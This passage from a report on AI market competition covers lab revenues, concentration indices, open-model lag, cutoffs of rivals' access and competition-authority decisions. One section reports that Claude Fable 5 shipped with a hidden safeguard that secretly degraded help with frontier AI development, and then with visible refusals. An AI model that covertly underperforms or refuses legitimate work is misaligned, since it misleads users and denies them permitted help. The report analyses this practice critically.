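OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though. Most are developers who chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably more sensitive to price than a bank that buys Claude through its Amazon account. Wing VC points out that direct use of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao generates far more traffic than OpenRouter handles.

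Traffic also differs from spending. If Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token as American ones, two-thirds of the tokens would bring in only a sixth of the money. Evli puts the revenue of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu at around a billion dollars, roughly 1% of what Anthropic and OpenAI earn. Epoch AI's estimate for six leading Chinese firms is about 10%, but it includes money they make indirectly through cloud services and advertising. By either estimate, OpenRouter traffic greatly overstates the Chinese labs' commercial position, and is better evidence of which models developers choose when switching is very easy.

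### Revenue

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Rijo gives Anthropic's revenue through June, taken from its prospectus, and *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) gives its third-quarter revenue from an amended version. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from its statements to investors and from press reports, including The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* (2026).

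| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | About $3.7 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | More than $13 billion (forecast) |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | About $5.7 billion (calculated from later growth) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10.0 billion |

The revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic's include the fees its cloud partners keep, while OpenAI's include only its own share of some partner sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). This accounting difference doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. If about 48% of Anthropic's sales still go through cloud partners, and those partners still keep 16 cents of each dollar, removing their fees would lower Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $1.3 billion, to $15.7 billion. Adding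 everything partners earn from OpenAI's models to OpenAI's revenue would narrow the gap further, but that amount is much harder to estimate.

Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to an analysis by The Information described in The Decoder. Together, the 34 were earning close to $80 billion a year. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* reports that Anthropic had about half of the total. Shares of 50% and 39% give an index of about 4,000, close to the figure for high-bandwidth memory. Akimitsu's conclusion that models are the least concentrated stage therefore depends on measuring releases or OpenRouter traffic instead of revenue.

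The market has also been growing fast, with little room for other companies. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that the two labs' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

### Consumers and businesses

OpenAI is still far ahead among consumers. 孙 reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October and that about 8.5% of them paid. A concentration index based on users would be misleading because many people use more than one chatbot, so the shares would add up to more than 100%.

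Anthropic's lead comes from sales to businesses. OpenAI earns about half its revenue from businesses, or roughly $5 billion in the third quarter. AlgeriaTech's *A Revenue Gap That Closed Faster Than Anyone Modeled* puts the business share of Anthropic's revenue at about 80%. If that was still true in the third quarter, Anthropic sold about $13.6 billion to businesses and $3.4 billion to consumers, which means it led in the business market while OpenAI led in the consumer market.

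AlgeriaTech also cites data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, and Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Over about a year, Anthropic's share of business spending on AI rose from 24% to 40%, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. The two labs' contribution to the index fell from 3,076 to 2,329, so the market probably became less concentrated as Anthropic overtook OpenAI. These figures warrant some caution because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and Ramp sees only its own customers' spending.

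Some applications are more concentrated than the market for business AI as a whole. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code's share of the business market for AI coding tools at 54%, which alone brings the concentration index to at least 2,916. Concentration outside coding is less clear. The Decoder reports that Perplexity (search), ElevenLabs (voice) and Cognition (coding) have each passed $500 million in annual revenue, but they sell different products, so a single index for all applications would be a poor measure of the choices any one customer has.

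Anthropic's sales are concentrated among large customers. According to Sacra, a research company, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 accounted for 74% of its revenue in the year to September 2026. The five largest accounts provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Customers this large can bargain for lower prices, which limits how much Anthropic gains from its large market share.

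### Compute

Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, but they use much of it for things other than frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate doesn't cover every chip owner, and it converts different chips to a common unit using their advertised peak speeds, which can differ from their performance on real work.

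Frontier labs use a much smaller share of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest runs other companies' models, recommendation systems, advertising and much else.

The labs' share is likely to rise. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's third-quarter bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion, and estimates that this spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If these rates continue, the two labs will take a growing share of the new supply until they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

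### How far behind are open-weight models?

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. On the index Raschka uses, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

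Open models' lag at release has shown no clear trend since 2024. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3. These figures slightly understate the usual lag, because Raschka measures each model at release, when its lag is smallest.

Other tests show longer lags. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. Mozilla used these measurements in September to estimate that open models were 4.4 months behind the best closed models, which could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. In October, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills. A company that needs a good general assistant can therefore use an open model if it accepts a short delay, while one that needs the best available security research has fewer alternatives.

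Mozilla found that the four best models on Artificial Analysis's index in September were closed and the next four were open. Open models therefore compete closely in the second rank, but none is an alternative to the best models.

### How the market definition changes the answer

The table gathers the measures for models. The last column gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same index.

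| Measure | Index | Equal-sized competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Releases by developer, 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| OpenRouter traffic by provider, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Business spending on AI, 2026 | At least 2,329 | At most 4.3 |
| Revenue of 34 AI start-ups, 2026 | About 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Releases by country, 2025 | At least 4,040 | At most 2.5 countries |

The start-up figure leaves out Google, the most serious competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's revenue from Gemini is hard to separate from the rest of its business, and Epoch AI had to estimate it for 2024 from web traffic and app data. But almost any estimate leads to the same conclusion. Assuming third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion for Anthropic, $10.0 billion for OpenAI, and $2.7 billion for the six Chinese firms combined (a tenth of the two labs' total), the index is lowest, at roughly 3,070, if Google earned about $13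 billion. If three companies each earned that $13 billion instead of just Google, the index would still be about 1,900.

Competition authorities decide which products belong in a market by asking whether a single seller of all the products in a proposed group could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would leave, the group is too narrow and should include the products they would switch to.

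This test would probably divide AI into several markets. For summarising documents or answering routine questions, an open-weight model from three months ago works well, and dozens of companies will host it, so a seller that raised its price by 5% would quickly lose customers. For the hardest programming and research, buyers have paid several times as much for the newest models, which only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regularly offer. Some customers, such as government agencies, have even fewer options because they cannot use Chinese models.

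The revenue measures best show the frontier labs' current position because they give more weight to the models customers value most. OpenRouter traffic is more useful for judging whether those labs could raise the price of ordinary AI work.

### Has the lead changed hands since 2023?

The company with the best model has changed several times. OpenAI was clearly ahead after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. A year later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on a user-preference ranking, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the same ranking in March 2025. Google briefly led the Intelligence Index in the autumn of 2026, before Anthropic regained first place with Claude Fable 5.2, which also set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index. PitchBook estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to twelve months, and recent leads have been shorter.

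The revenue lead has changed only once. OpenAI earned nearly ten times as much as Anthropic in 2024, but Anthropic overtook it in the middle of 2026, as Epoch AI had projected it might from the two labs' growth rates. OpenAI has kept its lead in consumer use. Further up the supply chain, Nvidia still dominates AI chips, TSMC still makes the most advanced ones, and ASML still has no competitor.

These changes have reordered the leading group without bringing many new firms into it. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had the highest revenue from selling access to their own models, and that no other AI company earned as much as $100 million. The same three companies have the best models today. The newcomers xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot have come close to them in capability but not in sales. A concentration index does not reflect changes in rank among the leaders,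 because three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give the same score in any order.

Anthropic could lose its revenue lead. OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50% in the third quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's 47%, after OpenAI released better models and cut prices. OpenAI is paying heavily to catch up, with an operating loss of $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Investors seem to expect a close contest. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, while Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its share sale.

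## Can firms that control chips, clouds or models shut rivals out?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models to companies whose products compete with their own, and they buy computing capacity from companies that train competing models. A supplier that competes with its customers may be tempted by foreclosure, which means weakening a rival by denying it an input or a route to customers, or by offering either on worse terms. Labs and large technology companies have cut off rivals several times since 2025, but examples of rivals that lost their place in the market as a result are much harder to find.

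### When does cutting off a rival pay?

Suppose a lab sells model access to a rival coding tool and earns $2 for each of the rival's customers, compared with $10 for each customer of its own tool. Cutting the rival off is profitable if more than 20% of the rival's customers ($2 divided by $10) switch to the lab's tool. If 30% switch, the lab gains an average of $3 for each of the rival's customers and gives up $2. If only 15% switch, it gains $1.50 and loses money overall.

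Competition between suppliers keeps this share low. If a rival can quickly switch to an equally good model, it will keep nearly all its customers, and the lab will have given up its $2 for nothing. A supplier therefore has the strongest incentive to foreclose rivals when its product has no close substitute.

A supplier pursuing AGI may want to cut off a rival lab even when doing so loses money today, because weakening that lab may improve the supplier's own chance of reaching AGI first.

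### Worse service instead of a refusal

A supplier can also keep selling to a rival but give it slower answers or fewer features. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models this choice for inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. In the paper, one lab sells inference to several identical application companies and also runs its own application. The lab sets the access price and the quality of service. The application companies decide whether to enter the market and how much to improve their products, and customers choose among the applications by quality and price.

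The gap between the service the lab gives itself and the service it gives rivals is

(1/*γ*) × { *α m S* [(1 − *S*) + *s*] − *pρη*/*q* }

Here *α* is the share of an application's quality that comes from inference, *m* is the lab's profit margin on its own application, *S* is that application's market share, and *s* is the market share of each rival. The first term inside the braces measures what the lab gains by attracting customers. The second term measures the access fees the lab loses when poor service drives rivals away. This term depends on the access price *p*, the probability *ρ* that a rival enters, the sensitivity *η* of entry to service quality, and the quality *q* that rivals receive. A higher *γ* means good service costs more to provide.

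The lab therefore discriminates more when its own application is very profitable or when inference matters more to customers. It discriminates less when access fees are high or rivals leave easily. The trade-off is the same as in the $2 and $10 calculation, except that the lab gives rivals lower-quality access instead of refusing them outright.

The main limitation of Besanson's model is that it has only one supplier. An application company that switches to another lab counts only as a lost customer, so the model cannot show how competition between labs would change the service they offer. Besanson acknowledges that software for switching between AI models weakens the incentive to discriminate, and leaves a version with several labs to future work.

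His numerical scores deserve little weight. He gives Google the largest gap, 0.27, and says readers can reproduce the scores from his formula and parameters. But the formula gives at most about 0.08 with his values for Google (*α* = 0.8, *m* = 0.4, *γ* = 1 and 20 rivals), even before subtracting lost fees. The ranking is best read as his judgement about which companies have the most opportunity to favour their own products.

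A direct test would be to send identical requests through a lab's own application and through its API, then compare speed, errors and limits over several months. By April 2026, nobody had published such systematic measurements. That spring, developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic of moving compute to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and an ordinary shortage of capacity could have caused the same problems.

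### When does integration help customers?

An application can also improve when one company owns both it and the AI model it uses. In the economic model by Xu and colleagues, the AI developer's usage fee reduces the application company's reward for improving its product, and a merger removes that fee. In their main numerical example, the application earns 5 per unit of use and pays a high fee of 2.5, so removing the fee doubles what it keeps.

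The disadvantage is that the merged company uses only its own model, even if a newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt. If the application company learns enough about a model by using it, the merger raises the companies' joint profit, consumer surplus and total welfare, because better adaptation outweighs the loss of choice. If it learns little, it would have switched to the newcomer without the merger, and the merger can lower all three. The harm is smaller if the merged company can still use the newcomer's model for some of its work.

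SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a popular coding tool, shows why access to other labs' models matters. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and was already training a model with Cursor. Working together might produce a better tool, but Cursor had also let its users choose among several labs' models, and those labs now had to decide whether to keep supplying a competitor.

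### Can chip suppliers starve a rival?

Nvidia is the firm most clearly able to shut rivals out, because it sells most of the world's AI chips and decides who gets them first when they are scarce. In February 2024 Jonathan Ross, then chief executive of the rival chip company Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* that customers kept their meetings with Groq quiet because they feared Nvidia would delay their orders. Ross had an interest in making this accusation, and he described customers' fears rather than an actual delay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that month that the company allocated its chips fairly.

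Nvidia has also used its position to help new companies. In 2023 it invested in CoreWeave, a small cloud provider that was among the first to offer Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia had a strategic reason to support CoreWeave, which, unlike Amazon and Google, did not design its own chips. But this support added a competitor in cloud computing, and the large clouds remained among Nvidia's biggest customers.

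Anthropic depends on competitors for its data centres too. The Creators AI's *Fable 5 Shutdown, SpaceX Buys Cursor, OpenAI Recruits McKinsey* points out that SpaceX could take back the capacity it rents to Anthropic if SpaceX's own coding agent grows. SpaceX would then lose about $3.1 billion a month in rent, which is a lot to give up for a chance to win some of Claude Code's customers. It might still take the capacity back if it needed the chips for its own models, and Anthropic would have trouble telling whether SpaceX needed the chips or wanted to shut it out.

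### Cutting off access to a model

Windsurf, a coding tool that competed with Anthropic's Claude Code, lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025, days after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reported that Anthropic gave less than a week's notice. Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. Its free and trial users could then use the affected models only through their own Anthropic accounts, and Windsurf offered them Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25% discount as an alternative.

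Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, cited a shortage of compute for limiting Windsurf's direct access to Claude, but he openly gave the main reason: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The shortage cannot be the whole explanation, because Cursor and two other coding tools seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models at launch, while Windsurf did not, according to The American Bazaar. Anthropic restored direct access that July, after OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf had collapsed and another start-up had bought it. Anthropic withheld an input from a competitor, but Windsurf could still sell its product with other models.

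Anthropic then cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. According to a *WIRED* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of using its coding tools in breach of its terms, shortly before the launch of GPT-5. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard" and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-5 within days, so the cutoff cannot have hurt it much.

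OpenAI did something similar a year later. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), it announced on 28 August that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day, giving the longest notice its contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

Some evidence supports this defence. Musk admitted under oath that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok, according to the research firm IDC (2026). SpaceX now controls both Grok and Cursor, so answers that OpenAI supplied to Cursor could help train a competing model. But nobody has accused Cursor of misusing them. Personal hostility may also have played a part, since Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI had gone to trial earlier that year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned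 Cursor* (2026).

The cutoff would make little sense as an attempt to take Cursor's customers, since OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic, according to Cursor. Hours after the announcement, Anthropic said it planned to add compute for Claude in Cursor, according to a fuller version of the Reuters story on Euronext. Another supplier filled the gap, a response that an economic model with only one supplier leaves out.

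State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) argues that Anthropic's terms give it the broadest grounds to drop Cursor, but that Anthropic buys compute from Cursor's owner. When two companies depend on each other, either can retaliate if the other cuts it off, so both have a reason to keep supplying.

### Contracts that forbid building a competitor

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI and Google also restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones. The usual defence is that rivals could otherwise use distillation to copy much of an expensive model cheaply, leaving developers less reason to invest in the next one.

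That defence fits a ban on training with a model's answers better than it fits a ban on every competing product. Anthropic sells a coding agent, an office agent and a general chatbot, so a literal reading of the second ban could cover a large share of its customers. It sells to many of them anyway, but the broad wording lets it cut off a customer that becomes too successful. A start-up may find it harder to raise money if investors know this.

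These terms will matter more as AI does more of AI research. If every leading lab forbids rivals to use its models for this work, established labs can still use their own, but a newcomer lacks the best research tools. A newcomer can use open-weight models, but these lag behind the best closed ones. There is no public case of such a ban keeping a new lab out of the market, although a founder who gave up for this reason would probably leave little evidence.

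### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic began to enforce its ban technically when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, disclosed a safeguard against helping with frontier AI development. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which covered work such as building training infrastructure and designing AI chips. Anthropic could alter a user's prompt or adjust the model to make its help less effective. *Behold Mythos!* explains that users would not be told when this happened.

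Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, called the policy anticompetitive and strongly objected to secretly making the model worse. Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard within two days. It explained in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones could target fewer requests and allow an earlier release. Flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or return a reason for the refusal on the API.

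Anthropic left the restriction itself in place. Its *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, defends the restriction on the grounds that helping other developers could lead companies without comparable safeguards to build dangerous systems sooner. Anthropic says it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It also says that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and that technical enforcement avoids helping those most willing to break them.

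Critics disagreed about how much the change fixed. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help rivals, even for partly commercial reasons, and that the serious mistake was doing so secretly.

Ball's charge has some merit even when applied to the visible version of the safeguard. The safeguard restricts help based on the kind of work a customer is doing, regardless of the customer's safety record, so a careful rival loses the same help as a reckless one. Anthropic's own researchers can use the unrestricted model. This doesn't prove that the safety reason is a pretext, because Anthropic would have trouble judging every customer's precautions and customers can still use an older model. There is also no evidence that the safeguard delayed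 a rival. The other leading labs have strong models of their own, so the restriction probably matters most to smaller developers.

Besanson proposes three conditions for accepting a restriction on a lab's best model as a safety measure. The lab should publish its reasons, give access to everyone with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors, and explain what would allow a wider release. He thinks Anthropic met these conditions in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to about twelve partners, including Google and Microsoft. The June safeguard meets the first condition, but it gives no rival an exemption for frontier development, and Anthropic didn't say in its explanation what would lead it to lift the safeguard.

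### Office software, phones and messaging apps

Google and Microsoft can bundle AI with software that customers already use. In January 2025 Google added Gemini, which had previously cost $20 extra per month, to its business office plans. Customers on the standard plan paid $2 more per month, whether or not they wanted Gemini. Microsoft added Copilot to its household Office plans that month and raised the US price by $3. Bundling can be defended as efficient because many customers got AI for less. But customers who preferred ChatGPT now had to pay for it on top of the bundled assistant.

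The evidence that bundling has shut out rivals is weak. Besanson cites data showing that Copilot's share of paid AI users fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026, despite the reach of Office. Microsoft also let Copilot customers choose Claude for some tasks, rather than favouring one partner's model.

Google has greater power over consumers, since about 72.5% of the world's phones run Android and 68% of web browsing goes through Chrome. A Google executive testified in 2025 that the company was paying Samsung to preinstall Gemini on its phones. This lets Google steer users, and its search advertising gives it a motive to do so. But ChatGPT has remained larger than Gemini.

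Meta went further in October 2025, when it changed WhatsApp's terms to ban general-purpose chatbots from the app's business tools from the following January. Its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp. Meta argued that the chatbots strained a system it had built for businesses to serve their customers, though it could have charged for the extra load. This is the clearest case of a firm shutting rivals out of a route to users. ChatGPT's users could open its own app, but the ban was a much greater threat to small assistants that reached most of their users through WhatsApp. Meta later made exceptions in some countries where competition authorities objected.

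### Hiring a start-up's team and licensing its technology

A large company can also remove a potential rival by hiring the people who run it. In a typical hire-and-license deal, the buyer recruits the founders and key researchers and pays for a non-exclusive licence to the technology. The payment compensates the start-up's investors, and the start-up continues to exist. This way, the buyer may avoid the merger review that an acquisition could require. The prices below come mostly from press reports.

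| Date | Buyer | Start-up | Price | What happened to the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft | Inflection | $650 million | Lost most of its staff and turned to business software |
| June 2024 | Amazon | Adept | $330 million | Lost its chief executive and stopped pursuing its own general models |
| August 2024 | Google | Character.AI | $2.7 billion | Lost its founders and relied more on others' models |
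| August 2024 | Amazon | Covariant | $400 million | Lost three founders but kept selling robotics software |
| July 2025 | Google | Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Lost its chief executive; Cognition bought the rest |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Groq | $20 billion | Lost its chief executive but kept its cloud service |

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had all trained general models and largely stopped doing so after their deals, so the market did lose independent developers. It is less clear that the deals caused the loss. Training costs were rising quickly, and Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 without finding a large source of revenue to pay for its models. The argument for the deals is that such start-ups were likely to fail anyway, and that the deals paid their investors and moved their researchers to companies with enough compute to use their skills. The researchers were also free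 to leave without a deal.

A product can survive the loss of its company's leaders, as Windsurf did. Within about six weeks, the company lost direct access to Claude, its planned sale to OpenAI and its chief executive. Google gained a strong team, but Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, then bought the rest of the company and kept Windsurf on sale.

Groq is the more worrying case because Nvidia already dominated AI chips, and Groq was one of the few companies selling a different kind of chip for running models. Ross, who in 2024 had described customers' fear of Nvidia, joined Nvidia under the deal. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still license its designs to others, but many of the people best able to improve those designs now work for Nvidia.

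## What have competition authorities done about the deals?

Competition authorities can block a merger or order a company to sell what it bought, but most deals between labs and large technology companies are not full mergers. Amazon, for example, is a major shareholder in Anthropic and a major supplier to it, but has no ordinary votes. Merger law covers changes of control, so authorities have spent much of their effort deciding whether they may examine such deals.

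### When does an investment count as a merger?

The UK's regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can review a deal only if it brings two businesses under common ownership or control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) distinguishes three levels of control:

- Material influence is the ability to affect another company's commercial policy, for example through a veto or because the company depends on a supplier.
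- De facto control is the ability to determine that policy without outright voting control.
- A controlling interest normally means a majority of the votes.

When an investor moves up a level, the CMA can review the move as a new deal. It can do so only if the target's UK turnover also exceeds a threshold (£70 million until the end of 2024, £100 million since) or the two businesses together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA has four months to act once the deal is complete and the main facts are known.

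US law requires companies to notify the government of large acquisitions in advance, but the partnerships that the FTC studied fell outside this rule. Weber and Levesque explain in *Cloud service-AI partnerships* that Microsoft did not have to report its investment because it did not amount to control of OpenAI, which was exempt anyway as a nonprofit. They add that Google and Amazon bought Anthropic convertible notes, which need no notification until they turn into shares. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, accused the cloud companies of structuring the deals to avoid reporting them. US agencies can still challenge a deal that nobody had to report, but only if they find out about it.

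### The UK's four decisions

Microsoft's hire-and-license deal with Inflection is the only one of the four that the CMA treated as a merger, even though Inflection continued to exist. The CMA reasoned in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that merger law protects business activities rather than legal entities, and that the development team is the core of any business that builds models. Even a team hired without other assets might qualify. To reach the 25% threshold, the CMA counted ChatGPT's UK visits as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI.

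The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK visits and had failed to build a lasting audience. Rivals could copy Pi's main attraction, emotional intelligence, if users came to value it. Potential business customers saw no advantage in Inflection's model. This reasoning suggests that the CMA might not clear a similar deal for a stronger start-up.

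Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic did not meet the size thresholds for a UK merger investigation. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million. It tried several definitions of what the two companies both supplied, and their combined share was below 25% under each one. The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, but it thought Amazon's right to consult Anthropic's management on significant issues could contribute to such influence.

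That result would be hard to repeat now. The current £100 million threshold is about 3% of Anthropic's worldwide revenue in 2025. Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review some purchases of small companies when the buyer has at least a third of a UK market and UK turnover above £350 million. The CMA would still have to show that the investor had gained influence.

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google's investment did not give it enough influence over Anthropic to qualify for a merger investigation, partly because Google had non-voting shares and no board seat, and other investors had similar rights to consult management. Anthropic also used Amazon as its main cloud provider, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. The two companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact, but it was mostly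 technical.

Some of Google's rights came from a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. The financial ties between Google and Anthropic have grown greatly since the decision, but Anthropic still has several suppliers, which was one of the CMA's better reasons for considering it independent.

#### Microsoft and OpenAI

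The CMA's last decision, in March 2025, concerned Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Microsoft admitted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had not thought the investment worth investigating at the time, because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time it looked closely, the deadline for reviewing that influence had passed, so it could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

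The CMA began asking this question in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had briefly hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff, and he might not have returned without that support. But Microsoft got less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events without driving them.

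The evidence about everyday business was more mixed. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, then in September 2024 described potential levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs. In 2023 OpenAI discussed a plan with Microsoft to work with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's, and the plan did not go ahead. But OpenAI had also raised money from new investors and made a deal with Apple. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute. The CMA relied particularly on this change when it found that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA added that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

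According to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry lasted one day, after fifteen months of preliminary work. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected the government had pressed regulators to favour growth. The suspicion is understandable, because ministers had replaced the CMA's chair in January 2025 with a former head of Amazon's UK business. But OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft, which is enough to explain the decision in Microsoft's favour. That decision would have been much harder to make a year earlier.

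### Google's AI investments and the search case

The US government came closest to breaking up an AI partnership in a case about search engines. It sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly with exclusive contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. No witness at the first trial described chatbots as a near-term threat to search, but chatbots were central to the case by the hearings on remedies in 2025.

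The Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. In a filing quoted by Mintz (2025), Anthropic replied that a forced sale would lower its market value, hurt its ability to develop products and strengthen its much larger rivals. The department dropped the demand in March 2025 because evidence showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space" (Department of Justice, *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment*, 2025). It still worried that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of future deals instead. In May 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) argued that giving notice would not threaten innovation.

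Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, rejected even a duty to report investments, finding it unrelated to Google's illegal conduct. He also refused to stop Google from favouring its own AI products. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, notes that he rejected such measures because the practices only "could" harm competition in future. Google therefore kept its stake and was free to add to it, which it did on a large scale in 2026.

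The remedy Mehta ordered in September 2025 deals with distribution. For six years, Google may not sign exclusive contracts for its Gemini app or make a phone maker install Gemini in order to get the Play Store. It may still pay companies such as Samsung for placement, but for no more than a year at a time and not on the condition that they exclude rival AI products such as ChatGPT. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that Mehta rejected a wider ban on payments because it could hurt phone makers, carriers and small browser companies that depend on the money.

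Google must also share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, and supply them with search results while they build their own technology. This could matter to AI companies, because a chatbot needs a good search index to answer questions about recent events. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the final judgment in December, extends the definition of a competitor to generative AI companies and names OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble renewing their qualification each year. The order covers AI products that answer questions on a wide range of topics, but not the AI features in Gmail or Photos.

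The contract rules took effect without Google having to sell anything or redesign its products, and they have probably done more to prevent harm than to undo it. OpenAI put ChatGPT's share of the US market at about 85% in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini, so Google had hardly locked ChatGPT out. The data-sharing requirement could help rivals more, but Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend that requirement during the appeal.

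### Investigations in the United States

The largest AI acquisition under review is Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), a survey for the research institute CEPA, reports that the Justice Department is asking whether the deal could restrict access to an important route for distributing AI. Nvidia might also steer the site's developers toward its own chips through CUDA, software that runs only on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips, clouds and models. Separately, the FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to companies it now competes with in data-centre chips.

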